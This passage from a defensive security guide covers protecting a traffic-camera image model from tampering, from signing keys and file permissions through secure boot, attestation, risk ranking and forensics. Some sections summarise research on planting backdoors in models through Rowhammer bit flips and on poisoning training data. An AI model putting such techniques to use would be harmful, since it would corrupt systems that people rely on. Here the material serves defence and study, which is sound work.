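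The team also needs a plan for a stolen release key. A thief could sign a package with version number 999,999, and the boards would reject every real update as too old. The team should install a second public key on each board before deployment and keep the matching private key offline in a safe. The team would use that private key only to replace the release key and reset the version number. Larger projects split such a key among several people. According to Nesbitt, in 2021 five keyholders signed Sigstore's root of trust, which gives its other keys their authority.

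Even companies whose business is protecting keys can have them compromised. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reports a breach at eMudhra, a certificate authority that vouches for the identity of websites. Browser makers blocked the affected keys. Chrome's team also searched the public certificate logs and found no fraudulent website certificates.

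A private signing key has no such log unless the team keeps one. The developer can record the hash and version number of every package the team signs, somewhere that neither the laptop nor the conversion machine can edit. If a board then reports a validly signed package that isn't on the list, somebody else has used the key.

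## What protects the model once it is on the device?

A signature check at installation verifies the model package only at that moment. The package then stays on the board's memory card for months, and the board reloads it at every restart. File permissions prevent most programs on the board from changing it, but an attacker with administrator rights or physical access to the board can bypass them. Stopping that attacker requires protections in both the operating system's kernel and the chip.

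### Why a read-only file can still be replaced

On Linux, every file and directory has an owner, with separate permissions for the owner, a group of accounts and everyone else. Write permission on a file lets an account change its contents. Write permission on a directory lets an account add, rename and delete the files in it.

A read-only model file can still be replaced if the program that runs the model can write to the directory containing it. The program can delete the file and create another with the same name, which the board loads at the next restart. An account that can write to the parent directory can replace the whole model directory in the same way, so the team has to protect every directory on the path to the model.

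A file's owner can also turn write permission back on at any time. The program that runs the model therefore shouldn't own the model.

### A layout for the camera boards

Each board already has a `deploy` account that can only upload packages. The team adds an `installer` account, which owns the model directory, and a `camera` account for the inference service, the program that feeds pictures to the model and counts the results.

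| Account | Upload directory | Model directory |
|---|---|---|
| `deploy` | Can write | No access |
| `installer` | Can read | Can write |
| `camera` | No access | Can read |

After an update to version 12, the model directory could look like this:

```
/srv/models/
    v11/
    v12/
        model.rknn
        tail.onnx
        metadata.yaml
    current -> v12
```

Each version has its own directory. `current` is a symbolic link, a small entry that redirects to another file or directory. An update goes like this:

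1. The installer copies the package from the upload directory into a new directory, `v12`. It shouldn't just move the files, because a moved file keeps its old owner and `deploy` could still edit it.
2. The installer checks the signature and version number of the copy. If it checked the upload first and copied it afterwards, a thief with the `deploy` key could swap a file between the two steps.
3. The installer removes write permission from the files and waits until the card has stored them, so that a power cut can't leave half a model.
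4. The installer creates a link to `v12` under a temporary name and renames it to `current`. Linux carries out this rename in one step, so a program that opens `current` gets either the old version or the new one.
5. The installer triggers a restart of the inference service, which looks up `current` once and loads every file from that directory. If it looked up the link separately for each file, it could combine the weights from version 11 with the labels from version 12.

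This layout protects the stored model from the inference service, which is probably the most exposed program on the board because it handles pictures of whatever passes by. An attacker who takes over the service through a flaw in its image software can't change the files it loads. The layout also prevents accidents, such as a cleanup script deleting the wrong directory.

The service's software, including the runtime, needs the same protection. Automatic installation of the Rockchip runtime works only if the service can write to its own software, so the team should install the runtime beforehand and remove that write permission.

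An attacker inside the service can still change the copy of the model in the service's memory or report false counts. Either attack lasts until the service restarts, and the attacker may be able to break in again.

Permissions don't restrict root. They also don't protect a memory card removed from the board, because the board's Linux system enforces them and a thief who puts the card in a laptop has root access there. The installer can write to the model directory by design, so anyone who steals the signing key can sign a bad package and the installer will install it.

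### Read-only mounts and the hash tree

A team can mount a whole file system as read-only, and Linux then refuses ordinary writes to its files, even from root. This helps against mistakes and damage from power cuts, but does little against an attacker with root access, who can remount the file system as writable.

Linux can instead check stored data while reading it. Its *dm-verity* feature, described in the Linux kernel documentation, does this for a whole read-only partition, a section of the card with its own file system. Like *Sentry*, it uses a Merkle tree, or hash tree, but it groups the hashes by block instead of in pairs.

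Suppose a 100 MiB model is split into 4 KiB blocks and each block is hashed with SHA-256. Each hash is 32 bytes, so one block can hold 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 hashes.

| Level | Calculation | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model data | 100 MiB ÷ 4 KiB | 25,600 |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 25,600 ÷ 128 | 200 |
| Hashes of those 200 blocks | 200 ÷ 128, rounded up | 2 |
| Hashes of those 2 blocks | One block has room for both | 1 |

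The root hash is the hash of the single block at the top of the tree. The tree needs 203 blocks, or 812 KiB, which adds about 0.8% to the storage. Small files need proportionally more because some hash blocks are only partly full. The camera team's 4.3 MB model has 1,050 data blocks and needs 10 hash blocks, which add about 1%.

If an attacker changes one weight on the card, the hash of the data block containing it no longer matches the hash in the tree. The attacker can correct the tree by changing one block at each of the three hash levels, but this changes the root hash. The board therefore needs only a trustworthy copy of the 32-byte root hash to detect a change anywhere in the 100 MiB.

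When the board reads a block, the kernel hashes it and checks the hashes up to the root. If any hash doesn't match, the read fails, and the team can also set the board to restart or halt. Two other settings weaken the protection. One only logs the mismatch, so the board would still load the tampered model. The other checks each block only the first time the board reads it, which saves work on slow devices but, according to the Linux kernel documentation, misses tampering that happens while the system is running.

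Memory cards also wear out, and a single bad block could stop a board from loading its model. dm-verity can store extra data to repair such blocks, and it checks each repaired block against its hash tree.

### Verifying a single file

dm-verity suits the operating system better than the model, because its partition is read-only and an update has to replace the partition's contents. For files that change separately from the system, the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes a similar feature that builds a hash tree for each file. The kernel then refuses every attempt to write to that file, whatever its permissions allow, and checks the data each time it reads it from storage.

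A program with write access to the directory can still rename or delete the file and put another in its place. Someone who has the card can also alter the file and build a new hash tree for it. To detect either change, trusted software has to get the file's digest, a hash that covers the root hash and the file's size, from the kernel and compare it with the value the team signed. The kernel returns the digest almost immediately, however large the file is.

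An fs-verity digest differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the team should put both in its signed statement. The installer has to enable fs-verity on each new file, because copying a file does not carry the setting over.

The kernel can also check a signature on the digest whenever a program opens the file. But according to the Linux kernel documentation, the program must still confirm that the feature is on for that file, and the check doesn't stop someone from swapping two validly signed files. If this check were the only protection, an attacker could put version 11's model where version 12's should be.

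These features save time for ordinary software because an application may use only a small part of a large file. They save less time for a model because loading one normally reads the whole file. The camera team benefits mainly because the check continues after installation.

### Secure boot

An attacker who can edit the launcher, the program that checks the model against its signed digest and loads it, can remove the check. Secure boot prevents this. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn et al., 2026) describes it as a chain in which the software at each stage of startup authenticates the next stage before running it. The attacker can't edit the start of the chain, which is code in the chip's read-only memory and keys in fuses that the manufacturer or owner can write only once.

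On a camera board, the full chain would be:

1. The code in the chip uses the key in the fuses to check the bootloader, the small program that starts Linux.
2. The bootloader checks the Linux kernel and the root hash of the system partition.
3. The kernel uses dm-verity to check each block of the system partition as it reads it.
4. The launcher, which is on that partition along with the team's public key, checks the model's signature and digests.

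With this chain in place, if a thief edits the card, the board won't start or won't load the model. An attacker who gains root access over the network can't make a lasting change to the launcher. The chain fails if any link is missing. For instance, if the board verifies its kernel but runs a startup script from a writable partition, an attacker can edit the script.

Secure boot also accepts old software with a valid signature, so it needs the same protection against rollback as the model. Because nobody can rewrite the fuses, burning the wrong key into them or losing the private key can leave the team with a board it can never update. The team should try the whole process on a spare board first.

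### The gap between checking and using

A check shows what a file contained when the check ran. An attacker who can change the file after the check but before the board uses it can make the board run a bad model, even though the check passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

The gap between verifying a model and loading it can be easy to miss in code. Suppose the launcher verifies the model file, then gives its name to the runtime, which opens the file again. Someone with write access to the directory could swap the file in between. It is safer for the launcher to read the file into memory once, check those bytes and pass the same bytes to the runtime. If the runtime accepts only a file name, the directory permissions have to prevent the swap.

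On a server with a separate GPU, the CPU usually checks the model and then copies it to the GPU's memory. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that an attacker with access to that memory, or to the connection between the CPU and GPU, could alter the model after the check. They propose hashing the model on the GPU, in the memory where it will run. The GPU builds a hash tree, so it can recheck one part of the model without hashing the rest.

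Hashing a model is fast enough to make repeated checks practical. Spoczynski and Melara say that hashing a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU. One of their example commands rechecks a running model every 30 seconds. At that interval, a camera board could process about 730 pictures with an altered model before the next check.

The design doesn't yet prove that the check's result is genuine. That proof depends on a planned Intel feature that would extend hardware protection from the processor to the GPU. Until the feature is available, an attacker who controls the software around the GPU could report a false result. The code is also written for GPUs, while the camera boards run the model on a neural accelerator.

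### Changes in memory after loading

An attacker can also alter a model in memory without writing to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the rows beside it. If a cell in those rows loses its charge before the chip's regular refresh restores it, its bit flips. This fault is called Rowhammer. *ROBBIN* (2026) notes that small manufacturing differences give each memory chip its own pattern of weak cells.

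The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. In an 8-bit weight, the lowest bit is worth 1 and the highest is worth −128. The converter stores the weight of 0.12 as 12. Flipping the lowest bit turns 12 into 13, and the weight becomes 0.13. Flipping the highest bit turns 12 into −116, and the weight becomes −1.16.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) used such flips to put a backdoor into image classifiers after the models had loaded. The test machine had an Intel desktop processor with a built-in GPU that shared memory with the CPU. The malicious program ran on the CPU and had no access to the GPU, but the GPU then used the altered weights.

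The tests covered three networks, each with 8-bit and 32-bit weights. On average, the trigger worked on 88.9% of the images that contained it, and accuracy on ordinary images fell roughly 6 points, from about 92.4% for the unaltered models to 86.3%. The loss ranged from 0.5 points for one 8-bit network to 11 points for a 32-bit one. A set of 500 reference images would easily expose the larger losses, since a 6-point drop means at least 30 changed answers, but a 0.5-point drop might mean only two or three.

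This attack doesn't change the file on the card, so the file's signature stays valid. dm-verity and fs-verity don't detect the altered weights in memory either, because they check data as it is read from storage. Restarting the board would reload the correct weights.

The attack works only if the attacker can already run a program on the machine, knows the model, has studied that machine's memory chips and can pause the program that runs the model. On Linux, an ordinary account can't pause another account's programs, so giving the inference service its own account stops an attacker without root access from pausing it. Wang and colleagues tested only one Intel machine. They plan to examine NVIDIA's Jetson boards, and nobody has reported a test on Rockchip's boards.

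As a defence, Wang and colleagues hashed the weights in memory after loading the model, just before it processed its first image. The check detected the altered weights and took a median of 206 milliseconds for 24.3 MiB. At the same speed, checking the camera team's 4.3 MB model would take about 35 milliseconds, slightly less than the board needs to process one picture. They ran the check only once, which would miss later bit flips. A board could repeat it every minute with little extra computation if Rockchip's runtime lets a program read the weights back.

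Root access makes memory much easier to reach. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) used root access on a Jetson AGX Xavier to read every weight of three models from the memory that the processor and accelerator share, without exploiting any flaw. Naskar was studying theft and didn't try to change the weights, but a team should assume that an attacker with root access can alter a loaded model as well as copy it.

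### What attestation can show

With attestation, a board gives a remote server signed evidence of the software or model it has loaded. The server can then notice a board that has started with the wrong software. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The server sends the board a random number, so that the board can't reuse an old answer.
2. A protected part of the chip hashes the software.
3. The protected part signs the hash and the random number with a key that ordinary software can't read.
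4. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved value.

The protected part must calculate the hash, because an attacker with root access could replace an ordinary program with one that always returns the approved value.

Many chips can protect the model with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area where code runs out of reach of the operating system. Arm's version, TrustZone, divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Linux, and a secure world for a small amount of trusted software. A company can also send a model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that have passed attestation.

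Even correct attestation describes the device only at the time of the check. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) explains that attestation certifies what software is installed but does not guarantee anything about what the device computes afterwards. A board could pass the check and send invented traffic counts five minutes later.

### Proving which model produced an answer

*VECODI* closes part of that gap with a proof of execution. The secure world confirms that a particular program read the sensor, ran a particular model to the end and produced a particular output. If anything interrupts the program, the device produces no proof. The person who checks the proof doesn't need to see the picture from the sensor.

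Kiri and colleagues built this for very small devices. Their test board had 256 KB of working memory and ran a 76 KB image model. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference of about 1.16 seconds, or 0.07%. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, which would add about 20% if the device signed every result. They exclude signing from the 0.07% because a simpler system would also need to sign its results.

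The secure world needed 1,523 lines of code. It would have needed 34,865 if the model's software had run there too, and more trusted code means more places for a serious bug. In a small test, Kiri and colleagues tried one example of each kind of attack they had planned for, such as reading protected memory or repeating an old request, and the device blocked them all. Their design assumes that the secure world has no vulnerabilities, and they don't consider physical attacks that disturb the chip.

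The camera team couldn't use *VECODI* directly, because it relies on a version of TrustZone for microcontrollers and the boards run full Linux. A 230-millisecond signature would also be too slow for a board that handles 24 pictures a second. A similar system could sign one total for each hour instead.

### Checking a large model a few layers at a time

Large models don't fit in a typical trusted execution environment (TEE), so *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks samples of a language model instead. Before deployment, it adjusts each layer slightly to embed a watermark, a hidden pattern readable only with the right key. While the model runs, the TEE repeatedly picks a few layers at random, copies them in and looks for the watermarks. If one is missing or wrong, the device stops the model.

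In tests on an Arm processor with the same mix of cores as the RK3588 in the camera boards, this increased the models' running time by an average of 9.3% with 4-bit weights and 8.3% with 8-bit weights. Running the whole model inside the TEE, one piece at a time, increased it by 472.8% and 626.3%, respectively.

Sampling can miss a change, and the odds depend on how many layers the attacker alters. If a model has *M* layers, the attacker alters *t* of them and each check samples *k*, the chance of escaping *r* checks is:

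P = [C(*M* − *t*, *k*) ÷ C(*M*, *k*)]ʳ

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 36-layer model with four altered layers, where each check samples four layers. The attacker escapes one check 61% of the time, but ten checks, enough for about 1,000 words or word fragments of output, only 0.7% of the time. If the attacker alters a single layer, the same formula gives an 89% chance of escaping one check and a 31% chance of escaping ten.

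Zhang and colleagues designed the system to stop resellers from running unauthorised models on a company's devices. When they retrained four layers on other data, all four failed the check. They didn't test a change to only a few weights in a layer, and a watermark built to withstand small changes might survive such a change. They also assume that the operating system is trustworthy, so the design doesn't cover an attacker with root access. A hash would detect any change to the sampled layers, so it suits a team mainly concerned with tampering.

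### Running the whole model in protected memory

Keeping the entire model inside a TEE protects it from anyone with root access, but usually makes it run much slower. Vandenberghe and colleagues did this on a Jetson AGX Orin with MobileNetV2, a model designed for phones. Their trusted software checks the model's signature, decrypts it and runs it inside TrustZone. They compiled the model to WebAssembly, a portable program format, to avoid rewriting the model for the secure world.

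In tests by Vandenberghe and colleagues, the model ran 5.61% slower as a WebAssembly program in TrustZone than the same program did under Linux. WebAssembly itself slowed the model more, and an ordinary Linux version ran about twice as fast as the protected one. They also couldn't use the GPU or run several threads at once in TrustZone's secure world. With this approach, the camera team would have to give up the neural accelerator it converted the model for.

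Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture removes some of these limits by protecting a whole virtual machine. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the company that owns a model sends it to the device only after checking an attestation report from the protected virtual machine. The protection added at most 22% overhead for models ranging from small image classifiers to a chatbot with 1.1 billion weights.

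No chip with the feature existed when Abdollahi and colleagues did this work, so they counted instructions on Arm's simulator. They call the results preliminary because the simulator doesn't reproduce the timing of real memory. The feature requires a newer generation of Arm processor than the RK3588 has.

### Which protection works against whom

A team can judge these protections only against a specific attacker. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defines four attacker profiles. The table applies those profiles to a camera board and adds file permissions and mounts, which the paper doesn't rate.

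| Attacker | Example at a road junction | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: chooses inputs and sees outputs | A passer-by holds up an object that triggers a backdoor | Testing the model before release | Every protection of the stored file |
| A2: controls software outside the trusted area | Malicious code takes over the inference service or gains root access | Permissions against the service; secure boot, verified storage, TEEs and attestation against root | Permissions and read-only mounts against root |
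| A3: has the device | A thief opens the cabinet and takes the board | Secure boot with verified storage; some TEEs | Permissions and read-only mounts |
| A4: has a laboratory | A specialist opens the chip and probes its circuits | Special physical protection, if the chip has it | Most protections on an ordinary board |

The profiles overlap because software alone can trigger some hardware faults. Oesch and colleagues give Rowhammer as an example, and cite two older attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, that broke particular TEEs by misusing the processor's power controls. A vendor's statement that a chip has a TEE is therefore weak evidence of protection against A3 unless the vendor also lists the physical attacks it tested.

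Oesch and colleagues expect a determined attacker to extract something from a captured device, so they also want to limit what the attacker gains by giving each board separate credentials and no power to sign releases. Attackers can also reach devices through the network behind them. In 2021, attackers reached 150,000 live customer cameras at the security company Verkada, which had neglected basics such as unique passwords and network controls. Secure boot on each camera would not have stopped them, because they came in through the company's own systems.

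Oesch and colleagues caution that even with secure boot and signed updates, "an approved artifact may itself be malicious". A model with a backdoor from training would pass secure boot, every hash check and attestation. Against such a model, they rely mainly on test inputs with known answers, which have the same limits as the team's reference images.

The team also has to decide what a board does when a check fails. Oesch and colleagues warn that shutting down a healthy drone or heart monitor because of a false alarm can do as much harm as an attack. A traffic counter is less critical, so a board that fails attestation can keep counting while the server marks its figures as unverified and the team sends someone to inspect it. If the stored model fails its check and the card has no earlier version that the team still approves, the board should stop counting and report the fault.

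## Which crossings carry the greatest risk, and which controls should come first?

The camera team's greatest risk is probably outside code that gets onto the laptop, because the laptop converts the model and holds the logins to all 50 boards. The order of the risks would change if the team locked the boards in a room, took them off the network or added a build server.

### Three questions about each crossing

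A team can compare crossings by asking how likely an attacker is to succeed there, how many boards one success affects, and how long the change would go unnoticed. With figures for all three, it could multiply them:

board-days per year = *p* × *n* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance of a successful attack in a year, *n* is the number of boards it affects and *t* is the number of days before anyone notices. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thief alters one board and the team finds out after 30 days. That gives 0.1 × 1 × 30 = 3 board-days a year. If there is a 1% chance that malware alters the package on the laptop, affecting 50 boards, and the team finds out after 90 days, the result is 0.01 × 50 × 90 = 45. The laptop would remain the bigger risk unless the chance of the malware attack fell below about 1 in 1,500.

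These figures are made up, and the real chances are unknown. The formula also gives every board equal weight, but an attacker who wants false counts at one junction needs only one board.

### How published analyses rate risk

Without reliable figures, analysts usually rate risks in words or on short scales. For the *SecMLOps* case study, Zhang and colleagues divided a pedestrian-detection system into 16 parts and rated each for the six STRIDE threats. One participant judged likelihood from known attack patterns, another the impact on the system, and a third the impact on operations. The impact ratings ranged from minor disruption to injury or serious financial loss. The table shows the likelihood ratings as high (H), medium (M) or low (L).

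| Part of the system | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of raw images | H | H | L | L | M | L |
| Supplier of pretrained models | M | M | L | L | L | L |
| Feature extraction and labelling (2 parts) | L | M | L | M | M | M |
| Training | L | M | M | M | M | M |
| Deployment | L | M | M | M | H | M |
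| Flow of raw images into the system | H | H | L | L | H | L |
| Five other data flows | L | M | L | L | M | L |
| Last data flow | L | M | L | M | M | L |
| Data stores (3 parts) | L | M | M | M | L | L |

The matrix rates tampering as high for two parts and medium for the other 14, so it doesn't help much in choosing among those 14. Both high ratings concern camera images, which anyone on the street can influence without touching the model package. The ratings also don't account for how many devices one change reaches or how likely the team is to notice it.

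Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes a way to score files that an organisation takes from outsiders, such as software packages and model weights. Each file gets four scores from 0 to 3:

- *A*, how much the file can do once it runs
- *I*, how precisely the organisation has identified the file
- *G*, how well it controls the route by which the file arrives
- *R*, how quickly it can find and remove the file later

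Brandes considers it defensible to use the file directly only if the weakest of the three protections, min(*I*, *G*, *R*), is at least *A*.

Suppose the camera team installs the newest version of its converter on the everyday laptop, directly from the internet. The converter could use the board logins, so *A* is 3. Nobody has fixed the version or controlled the route, so *I* and *G* are 0, and the file falls three points short. On a separate machine without those logins, *A* drops to 2. A lock file with hashes raises *I* to 2, but informal checks and manual removal leave *G* and *R* at 1, so the file is still one point short.

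Brandes developed the method on six types of file and hasn't yet tested whether independent reviewers would give the same scores. The method also covers only files from outside, so it can't be used to rate the transfer from the laptop to the boards.

### Upstream, workstation or device?

One view is that packages and pretrained weights matter most, because a single change upstream reaches many users. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries published a guide to these risks, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Its examples include a 2024 attack on an AI library that installed cryptocurrency miners on users' computers, and research showing that malicious model files still got past the checks on popular sharing sites. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM is another example.

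This is good evidence that upstream attacks happen and spread widely, but weaker evidence that they alter models. Attackers who don't know who will install a package tend to include code that is useful to them on any machine, such as a cryptocurrency miner or password-stealing malware. A backdoor in pretrained weights also has to persist through the team's own training.

The case for the workstation rests mainly on its logins to both the training host and the boards. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies in five countries, also gives it some support. The first item in its closing list of particularly important measures is to keep checking for intrusions on every device that people use for privileged access. Attackers have stolen developers' keys, but the published accounts don't show a stolen key being used to alter a model.

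Sen and Dasgupta give reasons to treat the edge device as the riskiest point. Attackers can physically reach edge devices, extract their keys and install malicious firmware, and patchy connections mean that less of what happens there reaches a central log. Their chapter is a review, so it shows which attacks are possible more than how often they happen. The internet scan for attackers' SSH keys shows that intruders do get into small networked machines, though usually over the network. Capturing one board compromises only that board, provided it shares no keys with the others.

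Much of the disagreement comes from picturing different attackers. A criminal who wants to make money from as many machines as possible will attack a popular package. Someone who wants to compromise this team's whole fleet will attack the laptop, and someone targeting a single junction can open its cabinet.

Reported incidents can't show which crossings carry the greatest risk, because they are a biased sample. A cryptocurrency miner slows a computer down, and the March LiteLLM malware crashed one, but an altered model that passes its tests causes no such symptoms. If only 1 in 100 such changes were ever publicly reported, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no reports from 50 real cases (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The lack of reports could also mean that real cases are rare, since most attackers have little to gain from a false traffic count.

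### A ranking for the 50 cameras

The table ranks the crossings by editorial judgement, not measurement, for a setup the team might start with. In this setup, the developer uses an everyday laptop with the board logins stored in files, and nobody signs the packages. The boards are in roadside cabinets, have public network addresses and still accept password logins.

| Rank | Crossing | Chance of success | Boards affected | Chance of noticing | Main reason |
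|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside packages to laptop | High | 50 | Low | Attackers often publish malicious packages, and the laptop can reach everything |
| 2 | Laptop to boards | Medium | 50 | Low | A stolen key gives an ordinary-looking login, and the boards accept unsigned packages |
| 3 | Packages and logins to training host | Medium | 50, after the next release | Very low | The team's master copy would contain the change |
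| 4 | Internet to boards | Medium | 1 to 50 | Medium | Attackers try constantly, but most want the computer and not the model |
| 5 | Pretrained weights to training host | Low | 50, after the next release | Very low | Few attackers could prepare weights that survive further training |
| 6 | Board's storage to its memory | Medium | 1 | Medium | A thief has to open the cabinet, which may interrupt the count |
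| 7 | Network impostor to laptop or boards | Low | 1 to 50 | Low | The attacker has to control part of the network path |
| 8 | Returned images to training set | Low | 50, but weakly | Low | One board supplies about 0.5% of the training images |

A difference of one place in the ranking means little. The last row ranks low partly because an attacker would need to poison a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues say that poisoning 5% to 10% of the data can significantly degrade a pedestrian detector. If each board supplies 0.5% of the data, an attacker would need ten boards to reach 5%, although a well-designed backdoor might need fewer images.

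### How the order changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last column, the build server, instead of the laptop, converts the model and sends it to the boards.

| Crossing | Starting case | Boards in a locked room | Boards with no network | Large team with a build server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' logins and code to build server | – | – | – | 1 |
| Outside packages to laptop or build server | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
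| Laptop or build server to boards | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Packages and logins to training host | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Internet to boards | 4 | 4 | – | 5 |
| Pretrained weights to training host | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Board's storage to its memory | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Network impostor | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Returned images to training set | 8 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Keeping the boards in a locked room makes physical tampering the smallest risk, since only someone with access to the room can reach them. The top five risks stay the same because none of them requires physical access to a board.

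If the boards have no network connection, a technician has to carry each new package to them on a memory stick, and a stolen SSH key is useless against them. Malware on the laptop can still alter the package before anyone copies it to the stick, so outside packages still rank first. Physical tampering rises to fourth because the board can't report its model version, and a change may go unnoticed until the next visit. If it goes unnoticed for 180 days instead of 30, the same attack causes six times as many board-days of wrong counts.

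A larger team gives an attacker more laptops to try. If each laptop has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of 40 is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The damage depends on what one developer's login can do on the build server. Requiring two people to approve a release helps, but the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October used two stolen tokens to get past such a rule.

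### Which controls to apply first

The best order also depends on cost and on which controls work only when others are in place. The costs below are rough estimates for the camera team.

| Order | Control | Cost | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn off password login, update SSH and record every board's host key | Half a day in the workshop | Boards against the internet and impostors |
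| 2 | Keep an offline copy and hash of every release and its inputs | An hour per release | Recovery and investigation |
| 3 | Convert on a separate machine with fixed package versions | A cheap PC and two days | Conversion against malicious packages |
| 4 | Sign packages, and have the boards reject unsigned or old ones | A hardware key and a week of programming | Everything between signing and installation |
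| 5 | Use separate upload, installer and camera accounts on the boards | Two days | Boards against a stolen login |
| 6 | Use separate accounts and write-once storage for training | One or two days | Finished weights on the training host |
| 7 | Compare outputs on reference images after conversion and on the boards | A few days, then little | Several crossings, but only in part |
| 8 | Add secure boot and verified storage | Several weeks and a spare board | Boards against physical tampering |

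The first two controls don't address the highest-ranked crossing, but they take so little effort that there is no reason to wait. The separate conversion machine comes before signing because a developer who signs packages on an infected laptop may approve whatever the malware has put there.

Secure boot comes last because it costs the most and protects one board at a time against a thief. A team with offline boards should move it up to just after signing, while a team that keeps its boards in a locked room could reasonably leave it out.

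### What official guidance asks for

NSA recommends most of these controls but doesn't estimate their costs. It asks organisations to check signatures and checksums, keep the hashes of each release in a secure vault, and run a full evaluation before deploying a new version. It requires multifactor login for administrative access, along with privileged access workstations, which are computers reserved for administrative work. The camera team's separate machines serve a similar purpose.

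The guidance is mainly for organisations that run models from outside developers in high-threat, high-value settings. Some of it is hard for a small team to follow, such as the rule that access to model weights requires two people, but the team could apply that rule only to signing releases. NSA also wants organisations to be able to quickly restore the last good version, which the camera team would have to sign again under a new version number.

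NCSC-NZ adds verified boot, a register of approved model versions and an "AI bill of materials", which lists what went into a model. It also suggests pruning or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden changes. The team shouldn't rely on this, because the pruning method that Rahaman and colleagues tested barely weakened their backdoor. NCSC-NZ leaves each organisation to set its own priorities.

Standards bodies have begun to turn such advice into formal requirements. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, has 13 principles, including securing the supply chain and documenting data and models. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

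The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* also covers small teams, because it counts even an individual who adapts a model as a developer. It tells developers to keep an audit trail that can support security audits and incident response. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code* (2025), developers should also release hashes for model components and log configuration changes.

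NIST, the US standards agency, is planning more specific guidance. Its draft outline (NIST, 2026) describes a planned set of controls for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which would fit the camera team's detector. NIST's project page lists these controls as future work.

### Records that show where a change entered

If a board starts giving wrong counts, the team needs to know whether to replace one memory card or distrust every model it has trained. It can work backwards from the board:

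1. Compare the hashes of the board's files with the record of signed releases. A difference means that someone changed the files after signing, either on the way to the board or on the board itself.
2. If they match, run the same images on a clean spare board. If only the suspect board gives wrong answers, the cause is probably its runtime, memory or hardware.
3. If both boards give the same wrong answers, convert the archived weights again on a clean machine. A different package points to the original conversion.
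4. If the packages match, compare the archived weights with the hash that the training host recorded when training ended. A difference points to the download or to later storage.
5. If these match too, compare the training code, images and pretrained weights with the copies and hashes that the team kept elsewhere. A difference shows which input changed.

The third step works only if the converter produces identical files each time. The fourth and fifth steps can miss an attack if an intruder on the training host has falsified the record.

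In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) studied which of these questions investigators can already answer. They listed the traces an AI system leaves at each stage of its life and judged whether current forensic techniques can interpret them.

| Question | Useful records | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| When did the odd behaviour start? | Test and audit results, user feedback, backups, version history | Established |
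| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Deployment scripts, hosting agreements, packaged files | Established |
| Did someone change the training data? | Prepared data, processing scripts, operating system traces | Existing ones need adapting |
| Did someone change the training settings, and with what effect? | Settings, training metrics, checkpoints, final model | New ones needed |

Staeves and colleagues therefore advise investigators to start with ordinary documents such as audit results and version histories, and often to leave the model itself until last. They checked their list against the US investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car hit a pedestrian. Of the 30 AI-related items they identified in the public files, 26 were governance records such as policies and audits, and none was the trained model. This was a single case that didn't involve tampering,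 so it doesn't show that the list is complete.

The camera team can store everything it needs. The weights and packages for 100 releases would take up about 1.2 GB, plus space for the training and calibration images. Version history can also speed up the search for the first bad release. With 16 old releases and a known trigger, the team could test the middle one first and halve the range each time, finding it in about four tests if every later release is bad too.

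Records are useful only if the attacker can't rewrite them. The NSA recommends storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs. The boards should send their login and installation logs to a separate server as events happen, because an intruder with root access can delete whatever is still on the card. If the team suspects that a board has been compromised, it should replace the card, because reinstalling the system on the old one would destroy the evidence.
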